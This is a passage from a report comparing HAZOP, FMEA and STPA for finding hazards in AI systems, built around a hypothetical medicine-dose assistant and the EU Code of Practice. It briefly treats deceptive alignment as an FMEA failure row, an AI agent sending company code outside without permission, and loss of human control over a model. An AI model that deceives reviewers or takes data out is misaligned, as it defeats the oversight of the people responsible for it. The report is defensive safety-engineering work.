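3. At each step, the analyst looks for every realistic alternative, including accidents and failed safeguards, and records the reason for leaving any out.
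4. The harms at the top come from a search through the system's functions and uses that somebody else could repeat.

A threat model that meets the first three conditions is a top-down analysis of one harm, comparable to a good fault tree. The fourth condition applies to a developer's whole set of threat models. If the set does not meet this condition, the developer has analysed some hazards well but has not shown that it looked for the others.

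| Source | System described | Where the pathway ends | How alternatives are found | Where the harms come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, including people and procedures | At a listed outcome, such as weights leaving the servers | Testers look for strategies | Developers specify them |
| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly the bare model | At a test score | Earlier research and experts | Cyber attack, as one domain of a larger safety case |
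| Murray and colleagues, 2025 | Attackers and targets in detail, the developer's safeguards much less | At yearly damage in dollars | A grid of attackers, targets and methods, then pruning | Cyber attack, chosen in advance |
| Anterola and colleagues, 2026 | Release conditions, as a single multiplier | At yearly damage in dollars | Representative pathways for each type of attacker | Domains that the main companies already track |

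Of these, the grid used by Murray and colleagues comes closest to a systematic search. It combines standard lists of attackers, targets and methods into 560 possible scenarios. The team then removes unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, favours those with a historical record, and adds some that only AI makes possible. A reviewer can check the 560 combinations and ask why a particular one is missing from the final set. But every combination includes an attacker, so the grid would never produce the hospital's accident. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method works for harms that build up through many indirect effects, such as disruption to the labour market.

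A developer could come much closer to meeting the fourth condition by reordering the steps in Clymer and colleagues' framework. Before listing the unacceptable outcomes, it would divide the system into parts and ask what each part could do wrong. The list would still include the outcomes the developer already worries about, but it might also include the hospital's accidental shutdown. The detailed threat modelling could go ahead as before.

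## Finding hazards with HAZOP and FMEA

Engineers have long used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how each part of a system could go wrong.

A hypothetical example can show how HAZOP and FMEA work. A company runs a general-purpose chat assistant, and some users ask it how much of a medicine to take. The assistant has a safety filter that blocks dangerous requests, a memory that stores facts from earlier conversations, and a referral function that directs people to a pharmacist or an emergency line.

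### How a HAZOP team works

HAZOP began at the British chemical company ICI, which was building larger plants in the early 1960s and having trouble starting them up. ICI first studied the design of a phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates this work to 1964 and the first run of the full method to 1968. The method reached a wider public in 1974, when an ICI engineer published it and an explosion killed 28 people at the Flixborough chemical plant, where engineers had fitted a bypass pipe without fully assessing the change. The first HAZOP course outside ICI was fully booked.

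A HAZOP needs a leader, a recorder and specialists from several disciplines, including someone who can speak for the designers and someone who can speak for the users. For the assistant, the team might include an engineer, a pharmacist, a moderator and a parent who uses the product. The team needs an up-to-date description of the system. They divide the system into parts small enough that they can state a "design intent" for each, meaning the behaviour the designers want. In a chemical plant, a part might be a length of pipe. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard, also allows a part to be a step in a procedure or a signal in a control system.

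The leader then combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" with the properties of each part to suggest deviations from that intent. For instance, "more" and "pressure" make "too much pressure". The team discusses the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, advise judging the consequences as if the protective equipment already in the design were absent. The recorder notes each deviation with its causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action. The team mostly leaves redesign for later.

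Crawley, who helped write the industry's guide to good practice, wants the leader to ask questions without supplying answers, and to notice when a quiet member raises an eyebrow. A session should stop when the team tires, which can happen within five minutes. The study ends when the team has covered every part, and should reopen when the design changes.

### Five guidewords applied to a dose question

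Suppose the team studies one function, answering a dose question, and writes down the design intent: the assistant gives the correct dose and daily limit for the person who will take the medicine, and immediately refers anyone who may have taken too much.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Gives no dose | Filter mistakes a parent's question for a sign of self-harm | Parent guesses | Packet label | Test the filter on ordinary dose questions |
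| More | Gives too high a dose | Memory supplies the parent's weight for a child | Child takes an overdose | Software compares weight with age | Ask who will take the medicine |
| Part of | Gives a single dose without the daily limit | User has asked for short answers | User repeats the dose too often | Packet label | Include the limit in every dose answer |
| Other than | Gives the dose of another medicine | Two medicines have similar names | User takes a harmful or useless dose | None | Confirm the name and strength first |
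| Late | Refers an overdose case after several questions | Assistant tries to collect missing details | Treatment starts late | None | Give the emergency number first |

None of these actions requires understanding how the model works internally. Two of the causes, in the filter and the memory, are outside the model, so testing the model alone would miss them.

Guidewords that seem irrelevant to a chat assistant can still reveal hazards. "Reverse" suits a pipe, where liquid can flow backwards, but information can also flow the wrong way in a conversation. For example, a user might mention that their usual dose is three tablets, and the assistant might accept the figure when it should have checked it. Crawley complains about teams that apply every guideword even when the result is meaningless, and recommends choosing realistic combinations in advance. A leader who did this too strictly would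 miss the dosing hazard.

### How FMEA scores failures

FMEA starts from a system's parts and works up to the effects of their failures. It has been used since the 1940s, according to *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). By 1980 the US Department of Defense had a written procedure for it, which *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) still cites.

The people who know a part or process best can do much of the work, so the engineers who maintain the assistant's filter could analyse the filter. They need a list of its functions, or of the steps in a process. For each one they record:

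1. how it could fail
2. the effect, with a severity score from 1 to 10
3. the cause, with an occurrence score from 1 (rare) to 10 (frequent)
4. how the company would notice, with a detection score from 1 (almost certain to notice) to 10 (almost certain to miss it).

They multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number" and recommend actions, usually starting with the highest numbers. A round of analysis ends when they have worked through the list, but they should update it after major changes, unexpected failures and near misses.

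| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect | How the company would notice | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Supplies the parent's weight for a child | Stored facts are not tied to a person | Child takes a dangerous overdose | Software compares weight with age | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Safety filter | Blocks an ordinary dose question | Filter reacts to any large number of tablets | User guesses or gives up | Staff read complaints | 5 | 8 | 6 | 240 |
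| Referral | Sends the user to a closed helpline | Nobody updates the opening hours | Treatment starts late | Staff make an occasional test call | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |

The memory failure could kill a child, yet it ranks last because it scores 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, while a less severe failure scores 5 × 8 × 6 = 240. Multiplication is a poor way to rank failures because the scores are ordinal, which means they put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is 1.8 times as bad. The company could relabel the 9 as a 50, and move the 10 above it, without changing the order of the severity scale. The memory failure would then score 50 × 2 × 3 = 300 and rank first. The original order may still be right, since a rare failure that the company usually catches might deserve less attention than one that happens every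 day.

The occurrence scores can distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose a 2 means one question in a million and an 8 means one in fifty. Blocked questions would then be 20,000 times as common as the memory failure, but the formula treats them as four times as common.

In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with "Action Priority". Engineers still give three scores, but they look up the combination in a table that gives it a high, medium or low priority. The table puts most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. For example, scores of 9, 2 and 7 multiply to 126, and scores of 5, 5 and 5 multiply to 125, but the table gives the first set a high priority and the second a low one.

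Under Action Priority, the memory failure, with scores of 9, 2 and 3, still gets a low priority, and the blocked question gets a high one. The handbook removes the false arithmetic, but an AI company that used it would be relying on carmakers' judgement about which combinations of scores matter. The company would also still have to justify the scores of 2 and 3, which are hard to estimate for a new product.

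### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI carried out a broad hazard analysis of Codex several years before it wrote its current framework. Codex was an early model that wrote computer code and powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) summarised the findings and called for detailed impact analysis to become normal in major machine-learning research. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues described the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They compared it to a preliminary system hazard analysis, an early search for hazards across a whole system, so it was neither a HAZOP nor an FMEA.

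The team tested what Codex could do before looking for hazards. They acknowledged that this order might seem odd, but chose it because people did not yet understand how such models failed. They then looked for hazards in six areas: applications, alignment, system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences.

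The team gave each hazard a severity category from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E, then looked up the combination in a table, as with Action Priority. The lowest severity category included injuries with no lasting effects. Death was enough for the highest, which is a far lower threshold than the severity cutoff in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

The published analysis includes three sample rows. Two of them, biased code and code that repeats a user's bugs, fell in the worst band, where the company should stop operations and fix the problem immediately. The team expected controls such as documentation and blocked suggestions to lower both to "undesirable", the band in which senior managers decide whether to accept a risk. The other row covered malicious groups using Codex to build weapons systems. The team rated this catastrophic but improbable because Codex could write only short, tightly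 specified pieces of code, but warned that the risk might grow as the model improved. Models can now write whole programs, so anyone reusing that row would have to rescore it.

The analysis shows that a frontier developer can rank a bug copied by a programmer and a weapons system on the same list of hazards. The thoroughness of the search is harder to judge, because Khlaaf and colleagues left out the full list for lack of space and their six headings give a reviewer less to check than a guideword applied to every part of the system would.

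### An FMEA of an image generator

Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA to a text-to-image system. They interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and using the finished product to plan a film. The lead researcher spent about 10 to 12 hours on each stage.

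The analysis identified 22 possible failures in data preparation, 14 in the combined product and 11 in its use. Twelve of the 22 had clear social or ethical implications, although the researchers had not altered FMEA to look for them. Several came from asking whether a filter could remove too much as well as too little. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The product might then fail to interpret words used by artists from those groups. The researchers had not seen this problem widely discussed.

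Their scores also show the weakness of multiplication in practice. If nobody required engineers to filter out sensitive data, the model might reproduce it. This failure got the maximum severity of 10, but its product was 80 (10 × 4 × 2). A filter that removed too much harmless data, leaving the training set too small, had a lower severity of 8 but a higher product of 112 (8 × 7 × 2).

The researchers found 47 failures in roughly 30 to 36 hours of analysis, which is a good result for the time, but the count does not show how many they missed. They described the work as a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published discussions of image generators, which could confirm known problems but not show that the list was complete. They also found it hard to break the model's internal architecture into parts, so their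 results concern the system around the model.

### Stating an intent for a general-purpose model

Both methods require a statement of what the system is intended to do. A general-purpose model has no such statement because it has no single defined use, so the team in the dose example had to choose a function and write the statement themselves.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed these techniques for bounded, deterministic systems, and that frontier models can strain them because they are complex, general-purpose and full of interactions whose effects are out of proportion to their causes. An engineer can usually find and fix the cause of a sticking valve. But the assistant might answer a dose question correctly 99 times and wrongly the next time because the user phrased it differently, and the team could write little in the "cause" column except that the model is unreliable.

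Engineers have already applied HAZOP to work that is less uniform than a chemical process. In the early 1980s, they used it on oil drilling by listing the many different operations involved and studying each one. Crawley describes a 1984 study of the Clyde oil platform, which found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a device that removes gas from drilling mud. The engineers made the seal deeper. Gas later blew through the seal of a similar device on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which the owners had bought off the shelf. Crawley thinks the Clyde findings could have reduced the damage there.

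An AI company could also list operations. Suppose it chose 100 functions of its assistant and applied to each the eleven guidewords that Mocellin and colleagues give. At five minutes for each pair, the meetings would take about 92 hours, which is less time than ICI's engineers spent on one phenol plant. The work is therefore feasible, at least for a product, although the company would still have to justify its choice of functions, and users would combine them in ways the team had not studied.

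Recent adaptations offer other starting points. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* cites a 2025 engineering paper that applies FMEA to the development of a machine-learning model. This avoids much of the problem, because collecting and labelling data have a clear purpose even if the finished model has none. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and others, in which analysts work through a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do.

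*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to data, models, tools, people and organisations, and links each failure to causes, warning signs and controls. The failures it lists include changes to the documents a model searches, staff who trust the machine too readily, and unclear rules about when to escalate a problem. For systems that act on their own, it adds failures of planning and of communication between AI agents. Such a list would prompt the assistant's developers to ask who answers referrals at night. It only suggests types of failure, so the developers would still have to work out what each one means for a parent with a sick child.

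### Failures that combine, and harm without a failure

FMEA normally examines one failure at a time. Suppose the assistant's filter misses one overdose message in 100, and the referral function fails for one in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen for one message in 10,000. But if both rely on the same software to recognise an overdose, a new slang term for a drug could cause both to fail, and the rate could be as high as one in 100. Two rows in an FMEA table would not show this. HAZOP also handles combinations poorly. Mocellin and colleagues warn that teams may miss deviations that involve several failures, or fail to see how a small deviation in one part affects another.

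Touzet and colleagues show how someone might write an AI-specific hazard as an FMEA row. The part is the training meant to align a model with human aims, the failure is deceptive alignment, and the cause is that training rewards answers that trick human reviewers. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The row records the concern clearly, but it gives little detail on how reviewers, training and later monitoring would interact to let the deception continue, and the occurrence score would be a guess.

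A model can also cause harm when no part has failed. Codex learned to continue code in the style it was given, so it tended to add bugs when the programmer's code already contained one. Similarly, the dose assistant could give a user with flu the correct dose of a cold remedy in the morning and of a painkiller in the afternoon, when both contain paracetamol and together exceed the daily limit. An FMEA based on component failures would probably miss this overdose, because every component worked.

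HAZOP partly addresses this with the guideword "as well as", which covers cases where the system does everything intended and something else happens too. A pharmacist on the team who heard "the dose, as well as what?" might think of a second medicine. Teams can also question the intent itself. Crawley reports a HAZOP in which the team concluded that a written operating procedure was dangerous even when followed correctly. Neither result is guaranteed, because the guideword only prompts people to think. Mocellin and colleagues caution that the formal structure can make an incomplete study feel thorough.

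### The cost in time and expertise

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that teams building machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or similar methods, which need experienced safety engineers and a lot of time. They suggest having language models do part of the work while people check the critical steps.

For FMEA, language models seem better suited to drafting than to scoring. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) found that they help teams list failures, causes and effects faster, and can suggest ones the team had not considered. But the models' severity, occurrence and detection scores were inconsistent, and people had to check the results. A company could have a model draft 200 rows for the dose assistant, then ask a pharmacist and an engineer to delete the rows that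 make no sense and score the rest.

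## Finding hazards with STPA

The flu patient in the previous section took too much paracetamol although every part of the dose assistant worked. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find hazards like this as well as those caused by broken parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device and the ferries both worked as intended, but the ferries' motion caused the device to disable the cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

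The theory behind STPA is that accidents happen when the people and software in charge of a process do not keep it within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a bad instruction, missing information or two managers with conflicting aims. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein sums this up as "a control problem, not a failure problem". In this broad sense of "control", a pilot controls an aircraft, a regulator controls an airline, and a manager who sets a deadline controls the team that has to meet it.

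The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system.
3. Work out when each command in the diagram would be unsafe.
4. Explain how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe one could fail to take effect.

### From losses to unsafe commands

For the dose assistant, the first loss is that someone dies or is injured. The company might add the leak of private health information as another loss. The team then looks for hazards, which in STPA are dangerous states of the whole system. One hazard is that the dose a user got from the assistant is too high for the person taking the medicine. Another is that someone who has taken an overdose does not know to get help.

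Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage. "The safety filter fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, and a team that listed it as the hazard would tend to focus on filters and overlook other causes. They also recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long list.

This way of starting suits a general-purpose model better than HAZOP or FMEA does, because the team doesn't have to write down what the assistant is for. The team still has to decide what counts as part of the system, and the handbook's rule is to include whatever the designers have some control over. The assistant's answers and referrals are therefore inside the system, while the medicines a family keeps at home are outside it because the company doesn't control them.

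The diagram in the second stage is a "control structure". Commands, or "control actions", go down from each controller to whatever it controls, and feedback comes back up. A controller also needs some picture of the process it controls, and STPA treats a wrong picture as a common cause of accidents. The dose assistant's control structure might have four levels:

- **Managers** set release dates and staffing. They get a monthly report from the safety team.
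- **The safety team** writes the rules for dose answers and can suspend all answers about a medicine. It sees a sample of conversations, and any complaints that customer support passes on.
- **The assistant** gives doses and refers people to a pharmacist or an emergency line. Its only information about the patient is what the user types and what its memory holds.
- **The user** measures out the medicine and watches the patient.

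Just drawing the diagram can reveal a problem. This one shows that nobody at the company finds out what happened to the patient unless the user returns or complains. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a diagram of a Google system with only four boxes, in which the engineers immediately noticed that one controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions.

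In the third stage, the analyst takes each command and asks four questions about it. For the safety team's power to suspend answers about a medicine, the results might be:

| Question | When the command is unsafe | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Team leaves answers on after a regulator lowers the limit for a children's medicine | Parents follow the old limit |
| Wrongly given | Team suspends correct answers on a night when pharmacies are closed | Parents guess |
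| Wrong time or order | Team suspends answers before engineers have set up a referral to a pharmacist | Users get neither a dose nor a referral |
| Wrong duration | Team lifts the suspension before engineers have corrected the answers | Parents get the old limit again |

Every row includes the circumstances, because they determine whether suspending answers is safe. The analyst keeps a row even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard might fail.

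The same questions apply to the assistant's own commands. Giving a correct dose is unsafe if the user has already taken another product with the same ingredient, which is how the flu patient was harmed. An FMEA would probably miss this hazard, but STPA's second question, when a normal answer would be dangerous, leads the analyst to it.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, meaning that they cover every way a command can be unsafe. An analyst can still miss hazards, because the questions are only asked about commands that appear in the diagram. Answering them also takes domain knowledge, such as the fact that many cold remedies contain paracetamol.

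### A scenario that involves the whole company

The fourth stage produces "loss scenarios", which describe the causes of an unsafe command. For example, a loss scenario for the first row of the table would explain why the safety team leaves the answers on after the regulator has lowered the limit.

The team believes that the assistant uses the regulator's current limits. This was true at launch, when an engineer checked the limits every week, but the engineer has since moved to another project and nobody took over the checks. Two parents complain that the assistant's dose is higher than the one on the packet. Customer support files both complaints under "wrong answer", as its instructions require, but the safety team sees only complaints filed under "safety". A week later a pharmacist alerts the team directly. The team wants to suspend the answers, but it needs approval from a product manager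 whose bonus depends on how many people use the assistant. The manager asks for more evidence, and the assistant keeps giving the answers over the weekend.

The analyst would turn this into requirements, none of which involves changing the AI model. A named person must watch for changes to dose limits, support staff must send any complaint about a dose to the safety team the same day, and the safety team must be able to suspend answers without asking a product manager.

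The analyst also has to consider safe commands that do not take effect. For example, the team might order the suspension in time, but the change might reach the website and not the phone app.

### What HAZOP and FMEA would have found

The HAZOP in the previous section would have caught part of this scenario. With the guideword "more", the team could have listed an outdated limit as a cause of too high a dose and recommended regular updates. The team would probably have missed the complaints and the product manager's approval, because it was studying how the assistant answers a question. A team could run a separate HAZOP on the procedure for suspending answers, but somebody would first have to think of analysing that procedure.

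An FMEA might also have included a row for out-of-date limits, but it would have given the team less reason to look at customer support. The staff there followed their instructions correctly, and the danger came from how those instructions combined with the safety team's.

FMEA would have found some other problems faster. The engineer who maintains the list of helplines would easily think of the possibility that one has closed, whereas an STPA analyst might reach it only in the fourth stage, among dozens of reasons a referral could fail. FMEA also ranks the problems, even if its scores are flawed. STPA links each unsafe command to the losses it could cause, so the company can put the worst losses first, but STPA does not estimate how likely they are. Control structures also tend to leave out physical relationships, such as how a fire spreads between neighbouring machines. This omission matters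 little for a chat assistant but could matter a good deal for the data centre that runs it.

Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, draw a sharper division between the methods. They assign FMEA to failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA to systems that are reliable but unsafe. HAZOP, fault trees and STPA all cover systems that are both unreliable and unsafe. This division fairly describes where each method directs an analyst's attention, but the boundaries are less strict than the slides suggest. The FMEA of the dose assistant found a failure that could kill a child, and HAZOP's guide word "as well as" might have led a pharmacist to the second medicine.

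### Mylius's analysis of an AI agent

Mylius tried STPA on a frontier AI system at the hypothetical company described earlier. The concern was that the AI agent running the company's research experiments might send valuable code outside the company. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this situation, so Mylius could compare the STPA results with their sketch.

The analysis covered 14 entities, from the agent and its users to the internet. Mylius listed six losses and analysed one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, concentrating on one of the 18 hazards in the starting list. Using the four questions, Mylius identified many unsafe commands, with 15 examples for just four of the control actions. Mylius developed four of the unsafe commands into loss scenarios, chosen to illustrate different kinds of cause rather than for their importance.

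The causes included software faults, mistaken assumptions, unclear authority and conflicts between business goals and security. Several involved interactions between people and software, which testing the model alone would not reveal. Mylius concludes that a safety case would give more assurance if it addressed these causes, and suggests using STPA to check the coverage of companies' existing safety cases.

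This is good evidence that STPA can produce specific, useful results when applied to a frontier AI system, but weaker evidence that it finds what other methods miss. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so a full version might have included the causes it leaves out. Mylius acknowledges this, and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Nobody tested this by giving a second team the same description and the same amount of time without STPA.

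Mylius also had no access to a real deployment and took the control structure from a published scenario. An analyst inside a real company might find that some of the problems could not happen there, and would probably find others that the scenario does not suggest.

Mylius assumed that an existing threat model had already identified all 18 hazards, so the demonstration tested whether STPA could find the causes of known hazards. Its most important limit is that it did not test whether STPA could find hazards that a developer had overlooked, which is the main gap critics see in the companies' frameworks.

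The list also departs from the handbook's advice. It has eighteen entries, about twice the recommended number, and the hazard Mylius analysed names a component, the AI agent, as the sender of sensitive data. A broader version, such as "sensitive code leaves the company without permission", would also cover a careless employee or a thief, and an analyst could still spend most of the time on the agent.

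The six losses are also narrow. All of them fall on the company, including damage to its reputation, finances and productivity. Mylius notes that a full analysis might consider other stakeholders, and gives national security as an example. If a company left them out, even a thorough analysis would only look for ways the company itself could be harmed.

### Sepsis alerts, insulin and storyboards

Roel Dobbe argued for using STPA on AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Mylius cites. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon later tested the idea in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) by applying STPA to three systems: a simple statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. Rismani had also led the FMEA of an image generator described in the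 previous section.

The four stages worked for all three systems, but the researchers had to adapt them. They published the changes as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They considered a wider range of losses than engineers normally do. Their lists for the three systems had 14 entries, including a baby's death or injury, a patient's loss of privacy and an artist's loss of creativity. A wider list lets an analyst trace harms that a traditional safety analysis would ignore, but it makes the analysis longer and leaves more room for disagreement about which losses to include.

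They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. If a doctor is free to ignore a sepsis alert, the alert is only advice. If the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the software is in effect controlling the doctor, even though its code is the same. A diagram of only the first arrangement would hide the hazards of the second.

Rismani and colleagues added a type of loss scenario for systems whose abilities change. Retraining, an update or a new group of users can make a safeguard inadequate even if nothing breaks. They also repeatedly found that feedback between teams was missing. Developers often train a model on data that other people collected years earlier, and have no regular way to tell those people about problems with the data.

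The image generators are the closest of the three to a frontier model because people can use them for almost anything. The researchers found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for deciding which hazards anyone could control, so they analysed how an artist makes and publishes one storyboard. The artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all offer some control in that process. STPA does not require a statement of what a general-purpose system is for, but the analysts still had to choose a particular use before they could examine how people used it, and a frontier developer would have to choose several.

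Rismani carried out all three analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and Rismani checked the hazards against published research and with specialists. The work shows that STPA can handle very different kinds of AI, from a simple formula to an image generator. As with the earlier FMEA, these checks could not show that the list of hazards was complete.

### Google's experience and the question of cost

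The most common objection to STPA is that it takes too long. Much of the evidence comes from Google, which uses the method to prevent outages in its online services. Mylius reports an early pilot there, citing *STPA at Google* (Falzone and Thomas, 2021). Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Google could probably have avoided at least four major incidents if it had known about these defects earlier. If "part-time" meant half their hours, the pilot took about five person-months.

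That is cheap if the estimate is right, since a single major outage can cost far more than an engineer's salary. But it is an estimate of what would have happened, and Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Falzone and Sloss gave a later account in a 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. By then Google had analysed some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to losses. Each system took some weeks of engineers' time to analyse.

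The article explains the method through an outage that began in 2021. Google has a program that reduces a service's share of computing resources when it consistently uses less than its allowance. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, so it calculated an allowance smaller than the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but no one received a warning of the cut. When the delay ended, the program reduced the allowance, which caused a significant outage.

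The program had followed its rules correctly. The danger came from the information it received and from its failure to issue a warning. The engineers had paid much more attention to how the program adjusted allowances than to where its figures came from, a pattern they report finding repeatedly. Still, explaining a past outage is easier than predicting one. Google also has outages often enough to learn which kinds of scenario are realistic, while no AI company has a comparable record of catastrophes.

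Smaller analyses can take much less time. MIT's *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, or roughly 50 person-hours in total. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has cost much less than traditional methods in every comparison, but they have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

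Nobody has published the cost of a full STPA at a frontier AI company. In response to concerns about cost, Mylius argues that a company can start with the loss it cares about most, reuse much of the control structure diagram for other products, and save money by finding problems before release. Starting with one loss saves a limited amount, because the company still needs a detailed control structure to tell which commands matter for that loss. Reuse looks more promising. A company may replace its model every few months but keep the same approval process, support staff and incident team, so most of the diagram would stay the same. Analysts would still need to review the scenarios that depend on what the model can do.

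### Subjectivity and expertise

Critics may also object that STPA depends too much on the analyst's judgement. Mylius answers that there is little data on severe harms from frontier AI, so expert judgement may be more suitable than a calculation. This is a reasonable reply to critics who want numbers, but it does not address whether two analysts would produce the same results. They could disagree about which losses to include, where to draw the system's boundary and how much detail to put in the diagram, and each choice affects the rest of the analysis.

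A fixed procedure can reduce the differences in the later stages. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. A reviewer of the dose analysis could check that it considers wrong feedback, missing feedback and a suspension that never reaches the app, but would find it much harder to notice that the diagram had left out customer support. The remaining subjectivity is therefore mostly in the losses and the diagram, which are also the easiest parts for people outside the team to read and question.

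The objection about expertise has the best evidence. Mylius replies that people can learn STPA because it is systematic, and that someone who already works in system safety could do so within a few weeks. Most people at AI companies lack that background, and Google had more trouble teaching software engineers. Holthaus, who helped develop the training, reports that participants in a two-day workshop found it very hard to learn to draw a useful control structure, and struggled most with choosing the right level of detail. When Google offered a three-day course on the whole method, the places filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. They enjoyed it, but most never tried STPA on their own systems.

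Google's engineers had not seen how stories about spacecraft applied to their work, so Google responded with shorter tutorials based on its own software. It also began preparing recorded lessons in which people start analysing their own system as they learn, and an expert joins later.

An AI company could test all three objections with a small trial. Mylius suggests giving one or two people a single threat model, having them interview the staff who know the system, and comparing the hazards they find with the company's existing list. The company would also record how long this took. Judging by Google's experience, at least one of those people should have done an STPA before.

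## Identifying systemic risks under the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' "systemic risks", though European law does not oblige them to use HAZOP, FMEA or STPA. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

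Independent experts wrote the Code. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks that the drafters chose and to look for others. Bengio chaired one working group and Ziosi was vice-chair of another, so the Code is not independent of the reviews of risk management that each has since led.

### The legal definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the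 companies that build on it to the people who use their products.

Unlike the American statutes, the definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of monetary damage. A harm that affects people one at a time can therefore qualify if it affects enough of them. The Act does not define a "significant" impact, so the provider has to decide how many people are enough.

### The steps in Measure 2.1

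The Code sets out the identification process in Measure 2.1:

1. The provider lists risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It starts from five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature of each candidate, using Appendix 1.2, and the candidate's sources, using Appendix 1.3.
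3. It decides which candidates are systemic risks of this model.
4. It adds the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever the search has found.

While compiling the list, the provider must consider outside information, such as research papers, incident databases and interviews with the public. It must also consider what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents, near misses and the results of monitoring after release. Finally, it must consider any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, or from the Office's scientific panel.

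Appendix 1.1 adds examples of risks that providers "will draw upon", including major accidents, damage to infrastructure, discrimination, concentration of power, and harm to privacy, public mental health and animal welfare. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as controlling physical systems, and ten are tendencies in the model's behaviour, such as unreliability. The other 13 concern the model's tools, release and surroundings, including how many people use it and how closely anyone supervises it. Most developers base their own thresholds mainly on capabilities.

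The European Commission's text defines the four specified risks as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** risks from enabling "attacks or accidents" with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems".
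- **Harmful manipulation:** "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Measure 2.2 requires a signatory to develop scenarios for every risk it has identified, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". The signatory then builds risk models from those scenarios. The Code's glossary notes that people often use "risk modelling" and "threat modelling" interchangeably, so a signatory does its threat modelling after searching for risks, which is the order safety engineers recommend.

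### Emotional dependence as a candidate

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that 40 million people in the EU use each week, and also sells makers of companion apps access to the underlying model. Some users come to rely on the assistant so heavily that they lose sleep, stop seeing friends or cannot cope when the service changes. None of the four specified risks obviously covers this dependence.

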